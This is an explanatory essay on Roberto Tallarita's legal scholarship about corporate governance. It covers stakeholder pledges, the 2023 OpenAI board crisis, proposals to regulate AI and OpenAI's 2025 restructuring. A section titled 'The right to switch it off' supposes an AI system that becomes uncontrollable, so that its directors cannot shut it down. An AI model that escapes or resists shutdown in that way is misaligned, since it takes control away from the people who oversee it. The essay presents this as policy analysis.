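# Roberto Tallarita on the corporate governance of AI companies

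## Who is Roberto Tallarita, and why does he doubt companies' promises to serve society?

Roberto Tallarita is an assistant professor at Harvard Law School who studies corporate governance, the rules that determine who controls a company, whom its directors answer to and how others can replace them. According to his Harvard Law School faculty page, *Roberto Tallarita*, he was previously associate director of the school's Program on Corporate Governance. Before coming to Harvard, he spent more than a decade as a deal lawyer, first as an associate at Kirkland & Ellis in New York and later as a partner at an Italian firm. His research subjects include the theory of corporate law, corporate purpose, companies' political spending and the governance of AI.

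Tallarita thinks AI companies face the same problem as other firms, a view that builds on his earlier work with Lucian Bebchuk, the Harvard professor who directs the Program. In their main paper on the subject, *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), they ask whether company leaders who are free to protect employees, customers and the public will do so at shareholders' expense. They conclude that leaders will not, and they address this warning to people who, like them, care about those groups. They would instead protect these groups by law, through labor protections, consumer regulation and carbon taxes.

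### Whom directors answer to

In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and votes on the largest decisions, such as a merger. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, meaning they must by law act loyally and carefully for those they serve, and lawyers have argued since the 1930s about who that is. Delaware, the legal home of about 61% of the companies in the S&P 1500 index in 2020, firmly favors shareholders. In a 2010 case William Chandler, then head of the state's business court, wrote that directors of a for-profit corporation must promote its value for the benefit of its stockholders. In practice the duty is loose, because courts seldom second-guess a board under what lawyers call the business judgment rule, and a director who votes to raise wages can nearly always argue that the company will profit in the long run.

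Stakeholder governance, or stakeholderism, is the view that corporate leaders should weigh the interests of employees, customers, suppliers and others as well as those of shareholders. It has a mild form and a strong form. In the mild form, which Britain wrote into its Companies Act in 2006, directors consider employees or the environment as a means to shareholders' long-term gain. Bebchuk and Tallarita see no difference between this and ordinary profit-seeking. Milton Friedman, the economist who opposed corporate social responsibility, would not have objected to a company treating its staff well in order to keep them.

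The strong form, which they call pluralistic, treats each group's welfare as an end in itself, so a board might knowingly benefit workers at shareholders' expense. Only this version could change how companies behave. But its supporters have mostly declined to say which groups count as stakeholders, or how a board should weigh lost jobs against a higher share price. They leave both questions to directors, so the value of the approach depends on how directors can be expected to use that discretion.

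### Election, pay and the threat of a takeover

Directors generally want to keep their seats and gain seats on other boards. Shareholders who dislike a director can withhold their votes or go further and put up rival candidates in a proxy fight, but employees and customers can do neither.

Bebchuk and Tallarita cite research by financial economists to show that this pressure exists. After Pennsylvania passed a law against hostile takeovers in 1990, some outside directors opted their companies out of some or all of its protections. Over the next three years, they were three times as likely to gain another directorship as directors who had kept every protection. In a study of proxy fights between 1996 and 2010, the typical sitting director lost an estimated $1.3 million to $2.9 million in income. A low share price also attracts takeover bids, and outside directors typically lose their seats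 when a bid succeeds. It attracts activist hedge funds too, which buy a stake and press for changes in strategy or on the board. Chief executives face much the same threats, and those who lose their positions tend to end up in worse jobs.

Pay also gives directors and chief executives reason to favor shareholders. Tallarita and his co-author read the 2019 proxy statements, the documents sent to shareholders before the annual meeting, of the twenty public companies whose chief executives sat on the board of the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies. Company stock made up 56% of the average outside director's pay. On average, 91% of the chief executives' pay depended on performance, and the goals were largely financial. Three of the twenty companies (Eastman, Duke Energy and Marriott) tied the chief executive's bonus to any measured outcome for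 stakeholders. At Marriott, employee and guest satisfaction together accounted for about 3% of the chief executive's total pay. Duke gave employee safety a weight of 19%, the only substantial weight any of the companies gave to a stakeholder measure.

The authors think executives often serve themselves rather than shareholders. Still, several mechanisms tie leaders' fortunes to the share price, and none ties them to the welfare of stakeholders. The authors also doubt that good norms would be enough to protect stakeholders, because if norms were enough, companies would not need to give executives large stock awards to make them look after shareholders. That is a fair reason not to rely on norms alone, although it hardly shows that norms have no effect.

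### What leaders did when the law let them choose

The incentive analysis is a prediction that can be tested using American state laws. In the 1980s and 1990s, when hostile takeovers were common, more than thirty states passed "constituency statutes", which allow directors to consider employees, suppliers, local communities and others when deciding whether and how to sell the company. Labor unions supported the statutes because they feared layoffs, and managers lobbied for them as a defense against unwanted bidders.

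Bebchuk and Tallarita worked with Kobi Kastiel of Tel Aviv University to study how directors had used this freedom. In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2021), they examined every sale of a sizable public company to a private equity firm from 2000 to 2019 where the company was incorporated in a state with such a statute. There were 110 such sales, across 17 states. They chose private equity buyers because these have strong reasons to cut costs and often reduce employment, so a board with any concern for its workers should have shown it in these sales. For each sale, they collected the negotiation history and deal terms by hand.

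The boards had bargained, often hard, and shareholders received sizable premiums over the earlier share price. Executives frequently secured extra payments and a promise of continued employment, but employees got almost nothing. Agenda (2020), a news service for company directors, reported from the first version of the study that in 95% of cases leaders negotiated no limit on the buyer's freedom to fire people. Where there was a limit, the contract denied employees any right to enforce it. A few buyers pledged to keep the headquarters in place or to continue giving to local causes, but these pledges were vague and nobody outside the deal could enforce them.

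Bebchuk and colleagues considered four other explanations and rejected them all. Directors may have been unsure what the statutes allowed, or feared that shareholders would vote down a less lucrative deal. They may have expected courts to follow Delaware's *Revlon* doctrine, under which a board selling control must seek the best price. Or they may have assumed, as was common then, that shareholders came first. Against this last explanation, Bebchuk and colleagues point out that the most recent deals, struck when stakeholders were widely discussed, contained no more protection than the older ones. The boards that cared most about stakeholders might also have refused to sell at all, and so never entered the sample. Bebchuk and colleagues think this unlikely, because a board that wanted both a good price and to protect jobs could have sold with protections attached, and hardly any did.

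The study has no comparison group of sales in states without such statutes. It doesn't need one for its narrow conclusion, because if the protections are missing, the statutes cannot have produced them. But a sale is an unusual event for a company, and a board's behavior during one is imperfect evidence of how it treats employees from year to year.

### The Business Roundtable's pledge

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable published a new statement on the purpose of a corporation. The chief executives of 181 companies signed it, committing to deliver value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Under the Roundtable's previous statement, from 1997, directors' paramount duty was to stockholders, and much of the press treated the new one as a turning point.

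Bebchuk and Tallarita reasoned that a company which meant to change its treatment of workers or suppliers would put the decision to its board, as it would a merger. They contacted the press offices of 173 signatory companies and asked who had approved the signature. Forty-eight answered, and in 47 of those the chief executive had approved it without a decision by the board. The response rate is low, about 28%, and Bebchuk and Tallarita can only argue that the silent companies had no reason to differ. But the Roundtable did not dispute the finding. Its president, Joshua Bolten, said that most signatories believed they already ran their companies this way and so had no need for board approval. Bebchuk and Tallarita took this as a concession that the signatories planned no real change, and they seem right about that. However, asking about board votes cannot show whether the companies had been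 treating their stakeholders well all along.

They also read the corporate governance guidelines of the twenty companies on the Roundtable's board. Boards usually approve these documents, which state the principles they work by. Ten of the companies amended theirs in the year after the statement, but nine did not change the language on corporate purpose. The tenth, S&P Global, added that considering other stakeholders advances the interests of shareholders, which is the mild form of stakeholderism. At JPMorgan Chase, whose chief executive chaired the Roundtable when it issued the statement, the guidelines still described the board as overseeing management on behalf of shareholders.

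Some critics thought the missing board votes proved little, so the pair gathered more evidence. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, collected over 600 documents from the two years after the original statement, covering the 128 American public companies that had joined it. Most of these companies updated their guidelines in that period. Almost none changed the wording about corporate purpose, and a majority of the updated guidelines reaffirmed that shareholders come first. Shareholders of 26 companies submitted more than forty proposals about carrying out the pledge. Every company opposed them, and most said outright that signing had required no changes. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021), in *‘Stakeholder’ Talk Proves Empty Again*, a newspaper article based on an earlier count of the companies, reported that about 85% did not mention the pledge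 in the next year's proxy statement.

Bebchuk and Tallarita also found that the companies kept paying directors in ways that tied their interests strongly to the share price. Most of the guidelines required directors to own stock or receive it as pay so that their interests would match those of shareholders, and none required directors' pay to depend on any measure of stakeholders' welfare.

All this evidence comes from company documents and does not measure wages, layoffs or pollution. About 70% of the American signatories were incorporated in Delaware, which gave them a legal reason to keep shareholders first in those documents. But that reason does little to defend the pledge. If the law stood in the way of the strong form of stakeholderism, one might have expected the signatories to raise the problem, and neither they nor the Roundtable did.

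### Two costs, and the replies

One might still think that a hollow promise does no harm. Bebchuk and Tallarita disagree, and predict two costs.

One danger of these promises is that managers become less accountable. Stakeholders gain no vote and no right to sue, so when directors answer less to shareholders, no one else gains the power to hold them to account. Executives can cite employees or the community when they ask large investors to side with them against an activist fund, or when they ask legislators for protection from takeovers, as they did in the 1980s. Tallarita cites a considerable body of research that links insulating managers from shareholders to worse decisions and performance, which leaves less for everyone, including workers.

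The other harm is delayed regulation. If campaigners believe that companies will cut emissions on their own, they will put more effort into persuading chief executives and less into lobbying for a carbon tax. Donors may move to other causes, and officials who would rather not act gain an excuse to wait. To show what is at stake, the authors point to five large environmental organizations that together had annual budgets of over $500 million and more than 2,000 employees, which could be directed at either companies or lawmakers. The argument is plausible, but it is the least tested part of the article, because the authors identify no law that stakeholder promises demonstrably delayed. It also assumes that reform is politically possible. Colin Mayer, an Oxford professor who supports stakeholder governance, objected that corporate lobbying blocks reform. The authors found this objection ironic,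 since leaders who lobby against protective laws are unlikely to protect anyone voluntarily.

Martin Lipton, the corporate lawyer whose firm has long advised boards to resist activist investors, responded with four colleagues the day after a summary of the first version appeared online. In Wachtell Lipton's *Professor Bebchuk’s Errant Attack on Stakeholder Governance* (2020), they accused Bebchuk of using "cherry-picked data" and of supporting the position of activist hedge funds. They did not say which data were wrong, and they wrote before the survey of signatories had appeared. They mainly dispute the two costs and the reading of the law. They maintain that the law fully authorizes directors to consider stakeholders, and they regard what Bebchuk and Tallarita call insulation as room to build long-term value. They also think new federal laws would be too broad, and would be unnecessary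 if companies and investors embraced stakeholder capitalism. Bebchuk and Tallarita quoted that last remark in the published article, next to their claim that some advisers use the theory to deflect demands for reform.

A longer reply came from William Savitt, a partner at the same firm who had also signed Lipton's memo, and Aneil Kovvali, then at the University of Chicago. In *On the Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, published by the Cornell Law Review, they write that business leaders have had to focus too heavily on share prices and quarterly earnings, which has harmed both their own businesses and society. They accept that a more inclusive model will not solve every problem, but think it is urgent, partly to preserve the public legitimacy of the corporation. They say that doing nothing, which they call Bebchuk's prescription, should not be an option, but a call for carbon taxes and stronger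 labor law is not a call to do nothing. Their reply contests the conclusion of the incentive analysis more than its premises, since that analysis also describes pressure from the share price.

Kovvali made a sharper objection in a 2023 Columbia Law Review article. He challenged what he calls the "stark choice" hypothesis, that pursuing stakeholders' interests inside companies hinders government reform, so one has to choose between the two. *The Perils of Reforming Corporate Law to Favor Stakeholders* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) records that other scholars he had counted among the hypothesis's supporters defended their position the same year. Even if Kovvali is right, the finding that leaders bargained for almost nothing on behalf of employees still stands.

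The argument is limited more by the kind of company it describes. Bebchuk and Tallarita argue that directors favor shareholders largely because shareholders elect them. Writing a social goal into the company's charter does not change who elects them, as the two note about benefit corporations, for-profit companies that have such a goal in their charters but whose shareholders still choose the board. They also consider letting employees, customers and other groups elect directors, but see mostly problems. It is unclear who would vote on behalf of a customer base that changes every day, or of the climate. A board of rival delegates might deadlock, or its majority might ignore any single group. These objections rest on reasoning rather than data from a sample of companies, and they concern boards on which each group has its own representatives. A board chosen by a charity, or by trustees who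 own no shares, would not face the same threat of removal by investors, and the evidence from ordinary public companies does not show how it would behave.

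## What did Tallarita conclude from the 2023 crisis at OpenAI?

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, came into open conflict with investors, who do not elect the board. The directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within five days. In an essay on the episode published two weeks later in the Harvard Business Review, Tallarita argued that corporate governance could help with AI safety for a while, but that only governments could deal with the worst risks.

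### A charity in charge of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Its directors chose their own successors, and because a charity has no shareholders, they owed their fiduciary duties to its purpose of developing AI for the public's benefit. By 2019 they had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power they needed. OpenAI (2019) therefore announced a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could hold stakes while the nonprofit's board kept control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

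The cap left plenty of room for profit. Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion by 2023, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, puts a hundredfold return on that sum at $1.3 trillion. (OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors, so Microsoft's actual limit may have been tighter.)

The rules on control were stricter. Only a minority of directors could have a financial stake in the business, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees agreed in writing that the mission came first, even if they lost everything. But Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, warn that even a carefully planned structure is useless unless the directors carry out their duties. In their view, the directors who dismissed Altman acted responsibly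 if they doubted they could still supervise him.

### Five days in November

Fried and Reiter (2026) recount the crisis day by day in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*. On November 17 the board had six members. Altman, board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist. At noon Altman learned on a video call that he had lost his job and his board seat. The board said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors (Fortune, 2023). Brockman resigned in protest, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

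Microsoft, which owned 49% of the operating company, had learned of Altman's firing only minutes beforehand. It pressed for his return, as did Thrive Capital, another investor. When OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die, one replied that destroying it could be consistent with the mission.

On November 19 the board appointed Emmett Shear as the new interim chief executive, and Microsoft announced it would hire Altman and Brockman, along with colleagues, to run a new research team. The next day 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman, also signed. On November 22 the board gave in. D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

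### Why formal control was not enough

In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), Tallarita draws what the abstract calls "five lessons — and one dire warning" from these events. He starts from a conflict between profit and safety. A company that releases a powerful system early earns the revenue, but if the system is dangerous, much of the harm would fall on other people. According to Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors, he concludes that a company serious about its social purpose must limit the power of both its investors and its executives.

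OpenAI had tried to do this, and Tallarita thinks such attempts tend to fail. He borrows the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it in 2017 for the way public companies abandon their social commitments over time. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company because it plans to raise profits by polluting. Many shareholders would prefer the company to stay clean, but each has too few shares to affect the outcome, so they feel no responsibility for it and accept the money. Directors who foresee this adopt the polluting strategy themselves to keep control. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* credits Tallarita with first applying the idea to AI companies. He accepts that someone might design a structure that prevents drift, but says nobody has yet.

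No bidder could buy OpenAI against its directors' wishes, and Microsoft had no vote on the board. But as Matteo Gatti (2024) explains in *What Corporate Governance for AI?*, a review of Tallarita's essay for the online law journal Jotwell, Tallarita identified another way for Microsoft to put pressure on OpenAI, which was to hire Altman and his team. That would have been much like buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Limits on what a company may do are much less effective if its staff can take their knowledge to a company without those limits.

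Better contracts would not solve the problem, because investors can take their money elsewhere as easily as staff can change jobs. Tallarita expects that even if lawyers wrote a contract that completely prevented a company from putting profit first, investors would prefer rivals with vaguer commitments. The people who plan these deals also have little reason to write such a contract, since they have large investments to protect.

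Later events at OpenAI partly support Tallarita's argument about funding. In December 2024 the company announced plans to remove the profit cap. It complained in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the work. Fried and Reiter report that SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made new funding conditional on the cap's removal. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap but left the nonprofit in control. This suggests that investors objected more to a limit on their returns than to a board they could not elect, so Tallarita's argument is stronger against profit caps than against nonprofit control.

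### Independent directors still need a reason to act

Much of the 2020 case against stakeholder governance does not apply to OpenAI's board. Investors could not vote the directors out or help a hostile bidder replace them, and most of the directors had no stake in the company's profits.

Other parts of the case do apply to OpenAI. Bebchuk and Tallarita had found that corporate leaders' own interests did not depend on stakeholders' welfare, and they doubted that good norms could make up for this. OpenAI's directors were free from investor control, but they had no stronger incentive to serve the public. In the 2023 essay, Tallarita therefore says that independence is not enough, and that companies also need ways to encourage directors to pursue the social goal, such as outside scrutiny of their decisions. Tallarita (2024) also returns to his earlier concern about delayed regulation, warning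 policymakers in *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose* that relying on AI companies to regulate themselves "could be a fatal mistake".

Fried and Reiter cite the 2023 essay as an example of the standard criticism of such boards, that they will do too little to resist investors. They reply that directors who answer to nobody may also do too much. They compare OpenAI to Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, whose independent directors could overrule its owner, Unilever, to protect the company's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the license of the company's Israeli seller. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value in the dispute that followed, and then gave the seller everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream in Israel permanently. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors endangered investors' money but Altman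 stayed, and Sutskever and Murati, reportedly among the more safety-minded researchers, eventually left to found competing companies.

Two cases are not many, and OpenAI's investors did well after the crisis. A share sale in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. But the objection still matters, because the simpler account of 2023, in which profit defeats a well-meaning board, leaves out the fact that removing investors' power over directors does not improve the directors' judgment.

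Tallarita does address judgment in his advice on choosing directors, which he wants AI companies to make a priority. He wants them to look for more "cognitive distance", meaning a difference between how AI developers and outsiders see the risks. He thinks the board that dismissed Altman may have had too little of it because so many of its members were AI experts, and that the board that replaced it might have the same fault because it drew on mainstream business people. He also wants boards to reward members for the time they put in and for open-minded discussion. This advice is sensible, but it does not by itself stop investors or employees from defeating a good decision.

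### The right to switch it off

Tallarita's "dire warning" rests on the economic theory of incomplete contracts. No contract can specify what to do in every future situation, so the parties usually give one of them residual control, the right to decide whatever the contract does not cover. If a rental agreement for a machine doesn't mention some new use, for example, the owner decides. Similarly, nobody can list in advance every reason to replace a company's chief executive or delay a product, so the board makes these decisions.

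As Gatti explains, Tallarita regards residual control as the main safety valve in corporate governance. It works for ordinary hazards because the directors' decisions take effect. For example, a factory closes if they vote to close it. But if an AI system has become uncontrollable, the directors may be unable to switch it off even though they still have the right to.

The warning shows that someone must act before a company builds or releases such a system. It does not by itself show that governments should take over from boards, because a regulator could not switch off the system either. The argument about competition gives a reason to prefer governments, since a company that holds back alone risks losing money and staff to its rivals, while a law can bind them all.

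The theory also helps explain the events of November 2023, though this goes beyond Tallarita's own use of it. Residual control covers what a company owns, such as its software and equipment, but not its employees, who are free to leave. OpenAI also ran its models on Microsoft's servers, and Altman had said earlier that year that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut it off. The board had every formal power over OpenAI but did not control the people or computers the company needed.

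### If safety was not the reason

In his 2024 article, Tallarita writes that the board tried to fire Altman "due to safety concerns", and that its failure shows how hard it is to resist the profit motive. Eight days before the article appeared, OpenAI had published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale that gave a different reason for the decision. The firm had examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. It found that the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that they had the power to dismiss him, but that his conduct did not require it. According to the review, they acted hastily, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond, and did not expect the decision to destabilize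 the company.

The review was not fully independent of the people who benefited from the outcome. The committee that chose the law firm and oversaw its work consisted of Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the two new directors who joined the board when Altman returned (OpenAI, 2023). Gerut (2024) noted in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that the summary did not explain what caused the loss of trust.

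More detail emerged in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded, went to trial. According to Newsday, Toner testified that there was "no one single cause", but a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 describing a "consistent pattern of lying". Murati said that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). McCauley did connect the crisis to safety. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, she said that doubts were growing about whether the board had meaningful oversight just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

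This testimony fits the review better than it fits Tallarita's phrase. The directors do not seem to have acted to stop a particular dangerous product. But the two explanations partly overlap, because a board that cannot rely on what its chief executive says cannot judge whether the company is developing AI safely.

If the review is right, November 2023 is no longer an example of profit defeating a decision about safety. The argument about formal control still holds, because it does not depend on the directors' motives. The directors had the authority to fire Altman, and investors and employees without a vote forced them to reverse the decision. Tallarita's points about funding and uncontrollable AI do not rely on the firing. But the review also leaves open whether a board that had prepared better and explained itself would have kept enough of the staff to prevail. One case is not enough to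 determine whether the employees rebelled to protect the value of their shares, out of loyalty to Altman, or because the board had handled the matter so badly.

### Can better company rules help?

The Harvard Law Review chapter favors the explanation based on shares but acknowledges that this is speculation. It calls employees and suppliers with large stakes in a company's future profits "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as any shareholder does, and they can cripple the company by leaving. In the 2020 debate, employees were the weak group that directors neglected, but at OpenAI they were strong enough to defeat the board. If the explanation is right, they used that strength in favor of profit.

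One remedy in the chapter is to give employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it does not. But safety is hard to measure, and Bebchuk and Tallarita had already pointed out that chief executives can influence their own pay, especially when it depends on vague criteria. Share awards also typically pay out after about three years, while some dangers may take decades to appear. Another proposal is for companies to raise money through debt that turns into shares if they abandon their mission, reducing the value of everyone else's stake. They could then use the money to pay staff and suppliers in cash. The obstacle is finding enough investors to buy such debt. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* concludes that drift may be inevitable, and that citizens who take the risks of AI seriously should not leave them to private arrangements.

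Gatti is a little more hopeful about contracts. Because pay and market pressure push managers towards profit but not towards social goals, he argues, companies would have to write those goals down more specifically. He suggests several ways to do it:

- letting stakeholders appoint directors, perhaps with a veto over sensitive matters
- giving some stakeholders the right to sue on the company's behalf
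- widening directors' fiduciary duties and reducing their protection from liability
- changing how companies pay their executives
- adopting commitments that cost the company money if it breaks them

Tallarita offers these as questions for further work, and he doubts that anyone would properly represent society's interests when lawyers paid by managers or investors draft the terms. He also sees a limit to the whole approach. In his 2024 article, he writes that a contract could forbid particular deals but could not specify which chief executive to hire or when to dismiss one, which were the decisions at issue in 2023.

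### The case for public control

Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, reaches a similar conclusion about regulation from the history of harmful products. He now works with Wachtell Lipton, the law firm that defended stakeholder governance against Bebchuk and Tallarita. *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (Strine 2025) cites tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded gasoline, which companies sold at a profit without fully paying for the damage. Shareholders in such companies often earn back more than they invested.

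Strine would begin with strict liability, under which a company pays for harm its AI causes even if nobody can prove it was careless. Companies might later earn a defense by showing that their systems were safer and more reliable than human judgment alone. He would also stop companies from using subsidiaries that cannot pay to avoid liability. If the parent company could not cover the harm, its individual investors would have to. He also wants limits on corporate political spending, because he expects technology companies to use their money to weaken any rules.

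Liability of this kind gives companies a reason to be careful, but they pay only after the harm has happened. It is poorly suited to the disasters Tallarita has in mind, which could be too large for any company to pay for. He points out that the law usually responds to catastrophic risks with extraordinary controls, "of the kind used to regulate nuclear proliferation or biohazard". He thinks AI safety warrants the same effort. He says good corporate governance can help during the transition, but he calls the government's role inevitable and urges the government to act quickly.

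Three years later, the United States has some of these controls in practice but has not put them into law. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in all but name. Members of Congress have made three major proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest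 to what Tallarita asked for, because it would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. As of December 4, 2026, none had become law.

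## Who can hold OpenAI to its public mission?

Until Congress passes such a law, OpenAI's promise to serve the public depends on whether anyone can enforce it. In March 2024, shortly after Elon Musk sued OpenAI and Altman for abandoning the company's founding purpose, Tallarita wrote an article about the lawsuit. In it, he asks who has both the power and a good reason to make an AI company keep its promises, and he finds no convincing candidate.

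### Why protecting the board is not enough

Tallarita thinks the leading AI companies were right that investor pressure on directors is part of the problem. OpenAI's answer was nonprofit control, while Anthropic gave a trust the right to appoint some of its directors and eventually most of them. DeepMind, a British AI company, sold itself to Google in 2014 on the condition that an independent ethics board would oversee its most advanced work.

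But as he argued in 2023, independence from investors is not enough. These arrangements don't give anyone the means to correct directors who stray from the mission on their own. A board that never hears from an investor may still defer too much to a persuasive chief executive, and the public can't object by voting.

Musk sued to enforce the mission. His complaint quoted a 2015 email in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and proposed a new lab with a social mission. Musk said the two had made a "founding agreement", and he asked the court to order OpenAI to follow its mission and give back improper profits. Tallarita doubted that this agreement was a real contract. Even if it was, it committed OpenAI to developing AI "for the public benefit when applicable", and the board would decide when that condition applied.

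A more careful donor could write a stricter contract, perhaps forbidding OpenAI to sell or license its technology to for-profit firms or to give executives stock options. But no donor can foresee every decision a board will face. Courts might refuse to uphold a contract that took away most of the board's discretion, and a company bound by many fixed rules could not compete in a fast-moving field. Directors must therefore keep a good deal of freedom, and since outsiders can't easily judge their character, Tallarita wants someone outside the company to keep them under pressure.

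A nonprofit has no shareholders to sue its directors, so the state attorney general is usually responsible for holding it to its mission. Tallarita considers attorneys general too busy and understaffed to do this well.

### Disclosure and rival interests

Tallarita proposes two remedies. The first is for AI companies to disclose as much as listed companies do, including who owns them, what executives earn, their financial statements, their major contracts and their dealings with insiders' other businesses. Musk had based his complaint on the little that was public and guessed at the rest. Tallarita says public scrutiny is not a perfect substitute for legal enforcement but is much better than secrecy.

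The second remedy is to give outsiders legal powers over the company and a strong incentive to use them. Tallarita takes the idea from James Madison, who wrote of the American constitution that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Outsiders already push companies toward profit out of self-interest. An activist hedge fund, for example, makes money if its pressure on a badly run company raises the share price. Tallarita wants similar pressure for safety that continues even if the people who made the original promise leave or change their minds.

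Tallarita does not say what this instrument would be, and he writes that the challenge is very difficult and "perhaps insoluble". One reason is that a hedge fund can profit from a rising share price, whereas safety has no market price. Rewarding anyone who proves that a company broke its commitments might come close to such an instrument, and people who expose fraud against the government can already receive rewards under American law. Tallarita does not give this example, and it would work only if the commitments were precise enough for a court to tell when the company had broken them.

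### Musk loses on timing

Musk withdrew the lawsuit Tallarita had written about in June 2024 and filed a new one in federal court that August. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. OpenAI argued that Musk had supported earlier plans for a for-profit company and wanted to help his own AI business, xAI. On May 18 the jury found, after less than two hours, that he had filed his claims too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it, and Musk's lawyers reportedly planned to appeal, according to Tufts Now's *Elon Musk Lost, but Did the Public Interest Lose Too?*

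The case was decided on the filing deadline, so the verdict does not establish whether OpenAI betrayed its mission or test Tallarita's doubts about the founding agreement. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in Fortune that the trial addressed the wrong question, because both men were offering themselves as the guarantor of safe AI. He thinks no corporate form can protect a mission by itself.

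### What the attorneys general obtained

By the time of the trial, OpenAI had already restructured. Its December 2024 plan would have turned the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a social goal in its charter. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity working on health care, education and science. But OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. They agreed not to oppose a revised plan after OpenAI accepted 20 conditions, and the restructuring took effect on October 28, 2025.

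The table draws on the most detailed comparison, Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and three campaigners who had opposed the original plan.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 28, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full control | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints and can remove directors; can stop a release |
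| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, according to press reports | Roughly 9–19%, according to press reports | 26%, worth about $130 billion |
| Limit on investors' profits | Yes, with the excess going to the nonprofit | None | None |

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the sole right to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. Shareholders can remove directors too, but only by a two-thirds vote and no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. That is a strong defense for now, but it will weaken if OpenAI issues new shares that reduce the foundation's percentage.

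The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The memorandum signed by the California Attorney General (2025) also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues.

The other conditions mostly concern supervision. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorneys general every quarter, and members of a foundation committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission. It must also give 21 days' notice of any deal that would reduce the foundation's rights, and the attorneys general can hire experts to examine the deal at OpenAI's expense.

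In return, the foundation gave up two things. The first is the money above the profit cap. A 26% stake pays the foundation more if OpenAI does fairly well, but the cap was meant for the case in which AI made investors enormously rich. As partial compensation, the foundation will receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the foundation a reason to prefer speed over caution.

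The other loss concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people at most valuable work. OpenAI no longer reserves this technology for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's license no longer excludes it. Tyler Whitmer, one of the campaigners, calls this a "poignant loss" in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*. He still considers the final deal a significant win for safety and oversight compared with the original plan, which he describes as a "flagrant misappropriation". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also told Fortune (2025) that he had won concessions to ensure OpenAI would prioritize safety and use charitable assets for their intended purpose.

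I think Whitmer is right about the comparison with the original plan, which would have given the attorneys general almost no say over the business because their authority covers charities. Now they can act if the foundation's directors keep someone on the company's board who undermines the mission, or let the company release a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

### The same people on both boards

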